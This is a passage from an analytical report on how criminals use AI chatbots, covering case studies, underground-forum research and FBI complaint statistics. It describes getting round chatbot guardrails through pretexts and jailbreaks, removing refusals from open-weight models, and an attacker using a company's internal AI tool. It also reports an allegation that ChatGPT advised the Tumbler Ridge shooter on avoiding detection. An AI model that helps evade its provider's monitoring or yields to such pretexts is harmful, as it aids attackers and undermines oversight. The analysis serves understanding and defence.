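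In a later and far more damaging case, Tokyo police accused a 17-year-old from Osaka of using a program he had created with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million sets of membership data from the Kaikatsu Club chain of internet cafes. Jiji Press also reported in *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) that nobody had confirmed any misuse of the data. In July 2026 police arrested a second suspect, an 18-year-old who denies part of the allegations. By then the first suspect's case was before a juvenile court, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator* (2026). The amount of data taken depends on how many members the chain had, and is little indication of how much ChatGPT contributed.

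On 4 November 2025, false commands to the servers of Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service, deleted 46,812 customer accounts. Police later arrested a 15-year-old, who admitted the attack. According to Hiru News, he said he had written the code for closing accounts himself, found that it ran slowly, and then asked ChatGPT to help him complete it in another programming language. By his account, he could already delete accounts before he used ChatGPT. AI made the attack faster, and perhaps larger if speed determined how many accounts he could delete before the company reacted.

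In a fourth case, three boys aged 14 to 16 allegedly used ChatGPT to develop a program that took out mobile phone contracts in other people's names. AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) reports at least 2,500 contracts, worth around 7.5 million yen, or about 3,000 yen ($20) each. The program relied on victims' passwords and identity details that the boys had bought online. Without it, they would have had to fill in thousands of forms by hand.

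Programming requests can hide a criminal purpose as easily as the charity email described earlier. A request to speed up a slow program looks the same whether the program deletes the user's own test accounts or accounts belonging to 46,812 strangers.

### A video call with faked colleagues

The best-known fraud with faked video took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the British engineering company Arup received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain. He suspected phishing, but the fraudsters then invited him to a video conference, where the finance chief and other colleagues he saw and heard were all fake. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office.

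Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings of the real executives. The fake executives gave orders and hardly interacted with the employee before the call ended. This was less advanced than a deepfake that could hold a live conversation, but it was good enough for a short meeting in which a junior employee expected to listen.

This case has some of the clearest evidence here that AI mattered. The employee doubted the written request until the video call convinced him. Fraudsters impersonated company bosses by email and telephone long before generative AI, and another story might have convinced him too, but a group of familiar faces on a screen is very difficult to fake by older means.

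The fraudsters did not need to persuade a chatbot to help them. Any guardrail would have had to be in the tool that made the voices or pictures, but the police named no software in their account, so it is unclear whether the fraudsters encountered one. The UK AI Security Institute's fraud study gave chatbots low scores for practical help, but it tested only text, so those scores have little bearing on a crime like this one.

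### Sexual images made with Grok

In January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often under the victim's own picture. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, put the number of non-consensual sexualised images in the millions.

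Users could mostly get the images they wanted from Grok by asking, without a jailbreak or even a pretext. The refusals that Reuters and other testers had worked around with false excuses were largely missing, so the episode is evidence about xAI's choices more than about users' skill at deception. X first limited Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. It then announced that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing, which shows that the company could have set such a limit earlier.

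People could already make these pictures with photo-editing software or with apps sold for the purpose. Grok removed the need to find such an app, pay for it or learn to use it, and it was built into a site that already had the victims' photographs. Someone who would never have searched for an undressing app could make an image on impulse after seeing others do it.

The total is not a direct count of crimes. Sexual images of real children are illegal in many countries, but a picture of an adult in a bikini may be an offence in some places and cruel but legal in others. Owen and Hayes cite the episode to argue that Canada should bring chatbots under its online harms law. Their argument doesn't depend on the exact number, since even a small fraction of millions would mean many victims.

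### Attackers who had consulted ChatGPT

In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people, including five students, in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, and then killed herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her about eight months earlier, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. They banned the account but did not contact the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for doing so at the time. Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI had considered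 alerting the Canadian authorities but contacted investigators only after the attack.

Van Rootselaar got around the ChatGPT ban by using a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public, although the company had a system meant to detect returning banned users. O'Leary promised to strengthen that system. She also wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for going to the police so that it could report users who never mention a target, a means and a time, and that it would report the 2025 account if the company found it today.

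A looser threshold would lead to more reports about people who never attack anyone. Suppose 10,000 users a year write about violence in a way that alarms a reviewer, and five of them go on to attack someone. Reporting all 10,000 would give police 2,000 names for each attacker, most of them people who have dark fantasies or are writing novels. But if companies reported only users who gave a date and a place, they would miss any attacker who didn't mention them. Even a report to the police in June 2025 might not have prevented an attack the following February.

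What ChatGPT told her is less certain. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) summarises an article in the magazine Mother Jones. According to the article, the chatbot first refused to help with an attack scenario, then answered when she presented the request as hypothetical. It also allegedly advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. If the account is accurate, the same kind of simple pretext that worked for reporters also worked for a future killer, and the model undermined OpenAI's own monitoring. But the magazine did not describe its sources, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about the article.

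The full conversations may emerge in court, because survivors, witnesses and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province filed its case in California in September 2026, and that its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the government the chat history. Canadian police, who have separate legal powers, say that every company they asked for information complied. The attacker is dead, so no criminal trial of her will test the evidence.

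Even the complete record could not show whether Van Rootselaar would have given up the idea of a shooting without her conversations with ChatGPT. She had a weapon and knew the town, and a shooting of this kind needs little technical knowledge. If ChatGPT contributed, it may have done so by making the idea more vivid or more acceptable to her over many conversations.

OpenAI denies responsibility in a similar dispute over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A survivor sued the company and more than a dozen affiliates in federal court in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has also asked a court to dismiss a woman's claim that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not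 Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where the company's staff had reviewed the account. A lawsuit's allegations are one side's version until a court has examined them, though headlines about "ChatGPT's role" seldom make that clear.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Both main factions of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram, one of which is now the Islamic State's West African branch, have trained members to use AI and passed on what worked. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, studied how they did this in her report *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes the report as one of the first field-based studies of an active terrorist organisation's use of AI.

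Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-eastern Nigeria. They described using AI for help with weapons, planning, security and reviewing past missions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The tools included ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's finding that users had got round "some safeguards", which implies that other safeguards worked.

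She told the news agency AFP, in an interview carried in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that the groups had "really institutionalised" AI, with dedicated units and training in how to use chatbots. This is her most surprising finding, because researchers had generally thought that jihadists were adopting AI slowly. Company threat reports could easily miss this pattern, because a unit that shares a few accounts and asks mostly practical questions would look like a handful of ordinary users.

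Several former members can independently confirm that such a unit or training course existed, but their interviews are weaker evidence that its advice improved an operation, because that depends on each man's judgement. A former fighter may exaggerate a technology that impressed him, or attribute to it decisions he does not want to take responsibility for. The 57 interviews were with 27 people, so most must have been repeat conversations. All 27 had left the group, so they were describing older models than those available in late 2026.

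Boko Haram was already deadly before generative AI, and bombed the United Nations building in Abuja in 2011, eleven years before ChatGPT appeared. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter's plausible account of what changed: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." By his account, chatbots helped the group learn with fewer accidents. That could be a serious advantage, but Juelich would have needed similar units that did not use AI to measure it, and these are hard to find because armed groups do not assign fighters at random.

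Other researchers have seen related behaviour among sympathisers elsewhere. According to DW, Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, found extremists on Telegram sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. This makes it more plausible that such groups treat chatbots as a shared resource, but it does not confirm what the Nigerian fighters did with them.

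### The Binance theft, where the AI was the victim's

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean state group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. People quickly cited the theft as an example of AI crime. A day after the theft, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported one commentator's warning that it signalled a wave of AI hacking. Binance did not publish an account of the attack until four days later.

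That account describes a patient, mostly conventional operation. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, give the main stages:

1. **June.** An engineer downloaded malicious software disguised as an installer for a popular AI coding tool. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his colleagues.
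2. **September.** A fake recruiter put another engineer through several interviews and had him download a coding test that contained malicious software.
3. **20 October.** From that engineer's computer, and with the help of one of Binance's internal AI tools, the attackers took control of two more developers' machines.
4. **29 October.** They used stolen credentials to move cryptocurrency out of the exchange's wallets.

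The Binance hack involved AI twice, first as bait and then as part of the victim's own systems. No criminal persuaded a public chatbot to help in either case. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the hack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. He said of the other steps that "none of it required a model". Segal has a commercial interest because he sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, but his description fits the published timeline.

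Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, said after the theft that AI was making hacking much easier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presented this as Zhao blaming AI for the breach, although the quoted remark is about hacking in general. The published timeline doesn't show that the attackers used chatbots, though they may well have, for example to write the recruiter's messages. North Korean groups had already used fake job interviews for years.

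Better refusals in ChatGPT or Claude would not have stopped the use of Binance's internal tool. An attacker who controls an engineer's computer can often give such a tool instructions as that engineer, so a company has to limit what the tool can reach and require separate approval for dangerous actions.

Counting this single theft as chatbot-assisted crime could also make the total for 2026 appear to rise sharply. The original loss exceeds the $4.9 billion that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing to online fraud in all of 2024, although Binance and other platforms froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

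## What criminals say on underground forums

Underground forums are websites where offenders trade tools, sell services and ask each other for advice. They record failures that AI companies and courts rarely see, because users complain about products that don't work and laugh at each other's bad ideas. But many posts are advertisements or boasts, and researchers usually can't check whether users did what they describe.

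Early research was narrow. Lin and colleagues surveyed 212 malicious AI services in 2023, and a 2024 study by Shetty, Choi and Park collected some prompts from forums but relied mostly on interviews with law enforcement. For *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (2026), Dupont, Whelan and Paquette read 163 conversations from the first seven months of 2025. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas used CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels.

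The title of the paper by Hughes and colleagues names two possible futures. In a "stand-alone complex", one person runs software that does the work of a whole gang. In "vibercrime", a play on vibe coding (describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it), offenders use AI for coding and routine tasks, but the business of crime stays much the same. The researchers found elements of both, though in a much duller form than the names suggest.

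### From 808,526 threads to 3,203

The researchers searched CrimeBB for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". If any post matched, they included its whole thread. The search returned 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025. They then dropped every thread that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, leaving 97,895.

The size of that cut shows how loose the search was. Nearly nine in ten of the matching threads began before ChatGPT existed, so most cannot have started as discussions of it. "Model" is an especially broad term on forums where people run romance scams with photographs of women. Many of the 97,895 threads may therefore mention AI only in passing or not at all.

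The researchers sorted the pool of threads with a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar content. Each topic had to include at least ten similar threads. The model found 122 topics, from welcoming new members to particular types of crime, and eleven of them concerned AI. The researchers never counted more than 100 threads in a month within these eleven topics.

The program also left many threads ungrouped. The researchers checked it against six boards that one forum had set up for AI and found that it had not grouped 43.7 percent of the threads there. The topic counts therefore understate how much people discussed AI, though they can still show when interest in a subject rose or fell.

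### An AI model that mislabelled the threads

Hughes and colleagues also used an AI model to classify every thread. They ran gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's downloadable models, on their own computers for four days. The categories were describing someone using AI to code, discussing the practice in general, reporting a change in how someone worked, reporting overcoming a barrier, and none of these.

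The model put 97.3 percent of the threads in the last category and flagged the other 2,603. About 80 percent of the flagged threads were relevant, but the specific labels were wrong almost every time. A trial on 100 threads had looked acceptable, because fewer than five of them carried the two labels that mattered most. The researchers threw out the labels and treated the flagged threads as one group. Two of them then read three sets of threads closely:

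| How the researchers chose the threads | Number |
|---|---|
| At random, spread over time and forums | 300 |
| At random within the topics | 300 |
| Flagged by the AI model | 2,603 |

The flagged threads made up 2.7 percent of the pool but 81 percent of the close reading. They were longer and more detailed than the others, and mostly about AI coding. Hughes and colleagues warn that the flagged threads alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because the random samples revealed more common uses that the model had missed completely. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions to better understand ordinary conversation.

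The findings therefore rest on the judgement of people who read many forum posts, not on a count. They can show whether a use of AI is common or rare on these forums, but not what share of offenders use it.

### Cheap schemes at high volume

AI made the most difference in schemes that earn very little each time and so depend on volume. For instance, some users now have chatbots write the text for websites that they push up Google's rankings to collect advertising money. Others sell e-books written mostly by chatbots. Such schemes often bring in only a few hundred dollars a week and still take a lot of editing by hand.

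Criminals also use AI to run social media bots. Platforms catch automated accounts by looking for repeated wording and regular timing, and AI helps the accounts avoid detection by varying what they write. The University of Edinburgh's summary of the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, lists hiding such patterns among the most successful uses, along with running bots that harass women or make money from fraud.

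Romance scammers used AI to write to more people at once, clone voices and get fake profiles through identity checks, with mixed results. Some users said a fully automated chat was easy to spot once the other person asked a complicated question. Others complained that victims had grown suspicious, or had gone to chatbots for romance instead. One adviser suggested advertising that the woman was real and charging more for her, instead of automating.

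These complaints show how AI can raise the volume of fraud without raising scammers' incomes. Suppose a scammer sends 1,000 messages a week and ten people each pay him $20. With AI he sends 5,000. If his competitors do the same and each message becomes a fifth as likely to succeed, he still earns $200, but people receive five times as many scam messages.

The researchers saw very little use of AI in running ransomware, networks of hijacked computers or services that knock websites offline. Much of that work was automated before chatbots arrived. They found only speculation about using deepfakes to defraud companies, although the Arup case shows that someone had succeeded.

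### Coders save time and beginners gain little

Forum users who could already program generally liked AI. They used it instead of searching the web for an error message or copying standard code, and many of their success stories came from legitimate jobs or hobbies. They said a user needs to understand the code well enough to notice the model's mistakes.

Beginners reported much less success. One explanation is that the forums are already full of finished scripts that are free or cheap. A beginner can use one to attack a website without understanding how it works, and a chatbot's untested program is often a worse choice. When novices did post malware they had made with AI, experienced members often mocked it. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new software flaw or to make malware meaningfully better.

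They also doubt that chatbots will replace the forums as a way to learn. New members come for company and status as well as knowledge, and many said they did not want to talk to a machine. Several forums tried to revive interest by adding their own chatbots, which annoyed some regular members.

Dupont and colleagues found similar opinions about malware, but also some anxiety. One experienced programmer called AI-generated code unsafe, then admitted that he might only be trying to protect his job.

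### The market for dark AI

Forum members were excited about dark AI chatbots but seldom praised them. Until late 2024, sellers advertised new products on most of the major forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. Members asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted chats in which the model talked about crime in general terms. Hardly anyone described using the chatbots to get something done. Interest had been falling since early 2024, as members turned to jailbreaking ordinary chatbots.

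The apparent developers of one much-publicised product eventually conceded that it was only an unrestricted chatbot built on an old open model that anyone could download. They complained that the press had made it sound like more.

Dupont and colleagues counted 27 such products in 50 conversations, but 21 of them came up only once or twice. Members dismissed many as scams or as jailbroken versions of ordinary models. WormGPT was mentioned most often, 13 times, although by 2025 the name no longer referred to a single product. According to the security company Rapid7, its creator shut down the original in August 2023, and copycats have used the name since.

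Some of the best evidence comes from the leaked source code of one service. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in Russia examined the code and found an ordinary open model from Mistral, with instructions to pose as an AI without limits. It based its answers on public articles about cybersecurity. The service had advertised automatic network scanning and viruses that change their own form, but neither feature existed.

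More than 4,000 people had registered with this service, and about 200 had paid. Similar services charge between $60 and $700. If each customer paid once at those prices, the seller took in between $12,000 and $140,000 for repackaging a free model. Counting registered users would overstate the number of paying customers about twentyfold, and even those 200 may have stopped using it after a day.

Some products may be better. The seller of Xanthorox, for example, says he built his own models and runs them on private servers. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* points out that nobody can verify his promise of privacy. In September 2026, Markovic's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* reported that a subscription service called Luciferus was offering an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude. The security company Sophos found that Luciferus could generate malware, and its *Devil's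 advocate?* argues that such a service lowers the technical barrier to cybercrime. That is plausible, but writing malware is only one step in an attack, and beginners could already get malware from the forums.

Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) is more alarming, reporting that criminals now advertise, sell and deploy AI tools instead of merely discussing them. Trellix sells security products, and criminals' advertisements are weak evidence of what their tools can do. ReliaQuest, another security company, reached a conclusion closer to the Cambridge one. Its *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* found that most offenders try to get what they can out of mainstream models, because these are cheaper, faster and more reliable than purpose-built criminal ones.

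### Guardrails as a running cost

Guardrails can hinder offenders who prefer mainstream models. Forum users shared jailbreaks fairly easily at first, but after late 2024 they complained that methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week, sometimes within days. Hughes and colleagues took this as "compelling evidence" that guardrails make it harder for beginners to use AI for crime on a large scale.

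This conclusion is somewhat more credible because the researchers are critics of the AI industry and say it may seem surprising in a critical paper. Their wider finding, that AI has changed cybercrime little, fits their views better and so deserves closer scrutiny.

Members of the forums in Dupont's study described Claude as hard to jailbreak and DeepSeek as easy, which roughly matches the press tests. One user offered to pay for a working Claude jailbreak. Members also worried about being monitored. They generally believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police, and warned each other to remove identifying details from anything they typed.

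In 2023 one forum seller charged $1 for each fake nude picture of a woman. Customers paid because they could not get round the mainstream tools' refusals themselves. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices over time, since a guardrail that works should keep them high.

Having to find a new jailbreak every week matters most to offenders who earn little. Suppose a man makes $300 a week from 20 hours of sending scam messages, or $15 an hour. If he has to spend five more hours finding a jailbreak that still works, he earns $12 an hour. Some people in his position will give up. A gang that makes $50,000 a week can easily afford a specialist to do the searching.

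Public jailbreaks may also stop working quickly because AI companies and security analysts read the forums, so posting a method helps the developer block it. Someone who finds a good one therefore has a strong reason to keep it secret, and private jailbreaks may last much longer than a week. The UK AI Security Institute's testers found a way past every system they tried, and in the logs that Cisco Talos recovered, some offenders succeeded with simple lies.

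The forums also can't fully show how much crime the guardrails prevented. Offenders used AI most for blog posts, e-books and routine code, which chatbots rarely refuse to write. Guardrails may have kept them from more harmful uses, an explanation supported by the fact that public jailbreaks soon stopped working. Or the models may not have been much help with those uses, which the poor reviews of unrestricted dark AI support.

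### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. The extension added about 11,000 threads a month, compared with about 2,600 a month before. They don't present this as a fourfold rise in discussion of AI. Passing mentions of Claude or Gemini may explain much of the increase, since one matching word still brings in a whole thread.

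The main change was that forum users began coding with Claude in large numbers in January, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. They used it overwhelmingly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, such as building a website. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it, and more users were stuck with AI-written programs they could not maintain.

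Easier coding made few forum users rich. In a typical 2026 thread, someone announces a finished project, then complains that he can't make money from it. Freelance programmers reported falling prices and less work. Once everyone can produce software quickly, the skill is worth less, and success depends on finding customers or victims. Users also discussed AI agents, but mostly for dull administration and running bots. Fraudsters began cheating other forum members by selling them fake access to Claude.

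Jailbreaking remained a major concern, and the methods became more elaborate. This is consistent with guardrails having improved, but it also shows that people still thought jailbreaking was worth the effort.

The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for the earlier years. Of the 575 threads the researchers read closely, 548 came from the AI labelling that had over-represented coding discussions the first time, so the sample would tend to show a lot of AI coding even if criminals' habits had not changed. But the number of threads mentioning Claude also rose rapidly in early 2026, so the shift is probably real. The shift also makes the University of Edinburgh's headline about AI failing to make inroads look dated.

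*AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, describes forum members reselling access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and an increase since January 2026 in offers to hire people skilled in using AI. Sophos says it has not confirmed what the advertised AI tools can do. The Russian security company BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 posts. Its *Dark AI* (2026) reports that at least seven forums now have threads on AI-powered attacks, a subject that came up only sporadically before 2025. It also reports that attacks cannot yet be fully automated.

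### What silence on a forum can prove

Much of the Cambridge argument depends on what the researchers did not find. An offender who found a profitable use of AI might not post about it, since posting attracts competitors and police. One forum user wrote in 2023 that the few people who succeed never want attention, while some who fail become gurus and pretend to be successful. Dupont and colleagues also warn that members may share common knowledge and keep the valuable part private.

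Hughes and colleagues reply that a working method would leave traces even if its inventor kept quiet. Cybercrime is largely a service industry. People who find a good technique often sell it, buyers ask for help with it, and somebody gives it away once it has lost its value. Forum users posted plenty of guides and offers for AI-written websites, bots and romance scams. The researchers found no similar trade in tools and instructions for ransomware or malware, which they would expect to see if AI had transformed either one.

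This reply works well for methods that a beginner could buy, because it compares different crimes on the same forums. It is weaker for methods that earn more when used than when sold. A gang that makes $100,000 a month from a technique would have little reason to sell it for $500 and create its own competition.

The researchers sometimes treat silence as a sign of success rather than failure. Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined, and they suggest that users stopped talking about it because it had begun to work. This case differs from malware, because users reported successes with articles before they went quiet but never reported any with malware. Still, a drop in discussion can evidently mean that a tool has become routine.

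The sample also leaves out many of the most dangerous offenders. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and say they cannot draw conclusions about closed groups or larger criminal operations. The Chinese studio that, according to Anthropic, filled dating apps with thousands of artificial members succeeded at something forum users found difficult. The sample excludes states too, so Google could be right that some adversaries use AI on an industrial scale even if ordinary forum members do not.

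Dupont and colleagues partly fill this gap, because their 21 forums include several that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They judged that about 32 percent of the conversations showed high technical expertise, but concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of experiment and curiosity. Their sample ends in July 2025, before the rush to Claude, and an unknown number of the posts may come from undercover security analysts.

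Criminals also meet outside forums. In November 2025, the company that supplied Dupont's data was monitoring more than 87,000 cybercrime channels on the messaging service Telegram and 170 forums. Hughes and colleagues accept that some communities may have moved to Telegram or Discord, but argue that a real breakthrough there would have spread back to the forums, which remain large, active markets. That seems likely over a year or two, but a method only a few months old might not have reached the forums yet.

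### Whether free uncensored models make guardrails pointless

The strongest objection to relying on guardrails is that offenders can now avoid them for free. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, found that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 uncensored models made with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Software can now remove a model's refusals in minutes, and Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said a $400 laptop was enough.

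The Talos logs showed that offenders know about this option. Alice found a forum user asking how to get round a model's guardrails so that AI could make scam calls. Another member recommended a tool that removes them. Specialist groups may go further. A 2024 study by Davy and Lundrigan, cited by Hughes and colleagues, found that people in child abuse communities were retraining open models for their own purposes.

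Yet many forum users were unimpressed by the models they could run themselves, which they described as slow, demanding on hardware and far less capable. In June 2025 one member of an elite forum begged others to stop recommending such models, saying they would never offer "even 1% of the speed, power and depth" of commercial ones. That month another seller was asking $80 for accounts with a Google AI subscription that normally cost $250 a month. Purchases of such accounts suggest that buyers want the better model despite its guardrails and monitoring.

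Those complaints are now more than a year old, and open-weight models have improved greatly since. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading hosted models on 3 December 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI found a longer average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. For hacking, Barry puts the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, which analyses 17 benchmarks, gives different figures for tests with public questions and tests with private ones.

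| What is compared | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| Models that run on a home graphics card, August 2025 (Epoch AI) | up to a year |

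The gap is probably wider on private tests because developers can't tune their models to questions they have never seen. An offender's own tasks are more like a private test. The last row matters most for the man with a cheap laptop, because the strongest open-weight models are far too large for it. He can rent computers to run one, but that costs money and another company may be able to trace him.

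Whether these gaps protect anyone depends on the crime. A fraudster who wants a polite message from a fake bank doesn't need the latest model, and in the UK AI Security Institute's fraud study, a small uncensored model most readily produced usable material. For this kind of crime, guardrails on ChatGPT or Claude mostly stop people who won't bother to look for an alternative. There may be many such people, since plenty of offenders act on impulse or have little technical skill, but a determined fraudster can get round the guardrails in an afternoon.

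Guardrails matter more in hacking, where the best models can do things that weaker ones can't, but even there the protection is temporary. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Skilled researchers were using the model, and a beginner might have made no progress with it. But forum users' complaints from 2025 are no longer a reason to dismiss open-weight models.

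If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind hosted models in hacking, one will match September 2026's GPT-6 Astra in about March or April 2027. Someone will then probably remove the open-weight model's refusals within days. Until then, security teams can use the stronger hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before most attackers have anything comparable.

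## What crime statistics and surveys say about growth

Criminals can adopt AI widely without stealing any more than before. What fraudsters take depends on how many people they approach, how often an approach works and how much each victim pays:

*losses* = *attempts* × *success rate* × *average loss*

AI changes the total only if it changes one of these factors. The table uses invented figures for a gang that sends scam messages for a year.

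| Assumption | Written by AI | Messages | Success rate | Average loss | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 1 million | 0.010% | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| AI replaces the old templates | 80% | 1 million | 0.010% | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| AI doubles the volume, but people grow warier | 80% | 2 million | 0.005% | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| AI makes the messages more convincing | 80% | 1 million | 0.015% | $2,000 | $300,000 |
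| AI use stays the same, but the gang finds richer victims | 10% | 1 million | 0.010% | $3,000 | $300,000 |

In the second and third cases, the AI-written share rises eightfold and losses stay the same. In the last two, losses rise by half, once because of AI and once for an unrelated reason. Anyone who saw only the totals could not tell these two apart.

Crime statistics also depend on a fourth factor, the share of victims who report the crime. If that share rises, recorded losses rise even if crime does not, just as better detection increases the number of banned accounts. Attempts and success rates are even harder to observe, because most people delete a scam message and tell nobody.

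### The FBI's first count of AI complaints

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints from the public through a website. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of the year's 1,008,597 complaints (2.2 percent) "AI Related". These complaints account for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses (4.3 percent). IC3 did not use this label in 2023 or 2024, so its figures cannot yet show whether AI-related fraud is growing.

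The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. Analysts review complaints and add labels where they see fit, but they depend on what the victim noticed and wrote down. The count would therefore miss a person who exchanged messages with a chatbot for months without suspecting it, but would probably include someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by people.

The FBI notes that investment complaints mentioning AI came to $632 million, while all investment fraud exceeded $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap between the two figures doesn't show it, because the gap would look the same if most investment fraud used no AI.

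The share of complaints that mention AI varies a good deal by offence (percentages calculated from the FBI's counts):

| Offence | Complaints in 2025 | Mentioning AI | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and similar fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
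| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% | 0% |

Business email compromise is fraud in which offenders pose as a company's executives or suppliers to get an employee to send money. The FBI sorted only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI complaints by offence, so these percentages apply only to those complaints.

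The low figures for phishing and ransomware probably reflect what victims notice more than how often offenders use AI. Someone who receives a fluent email from a fake bank has no reason to mention AI, and a company whose files are locked cannot tell whether the attacker used a chatbot to help write the software. A cloned voice or a faked video of a celebrity is easier to notice.

Complaints that mention AI involve larger losses on average, about $39,900 compared with $20,700 for all complaints. At least part of this difference arises because investment fraud, which causes larger losses with or without AI, is far more common among complaints that mention AI. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 for complaints that mention AI and $118,500 for all complaints. In romance fraud, the average was lower for complaints that mention AI, at about $30,400 compared with $40,100.

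A few large cases can also dominate a category. American businesses reported about $30 million in losses from AI-related email compromise in 2025. The faked video conference at Arup in Hong Kong cost $25.6 million by itself.

Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion from 2024 to 2025. Even if all $893 million in AI-related losses were new in 2025, they would explain only about a fifth of the increase. AI's true contribution could be larger only if victims failed to recognise or mention some uses of it.

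### Older Americans and the $4.9 billion

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $4.9 billion in 2024. That figure covers everything they reported to the centre, including fake technical support and identity theft, and dates from before the AI label existed, so it does not measure AI crime. In 2025 the total reached $7.7 billion, of which $352 million, about 4.5 percent, came from complaints that mentioned AI. If the share had been the same in 2024, roughly $220 million of that year's losses would have been AI-related.

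The 59 percent increase in losses in one year is alarming whatever its cause. The FBI figures give both the number of complaints and the losses for this age group, which is enough to work through part of the formula. Complaints rose by 37 percent, so the average loss rose by about 16 percent.

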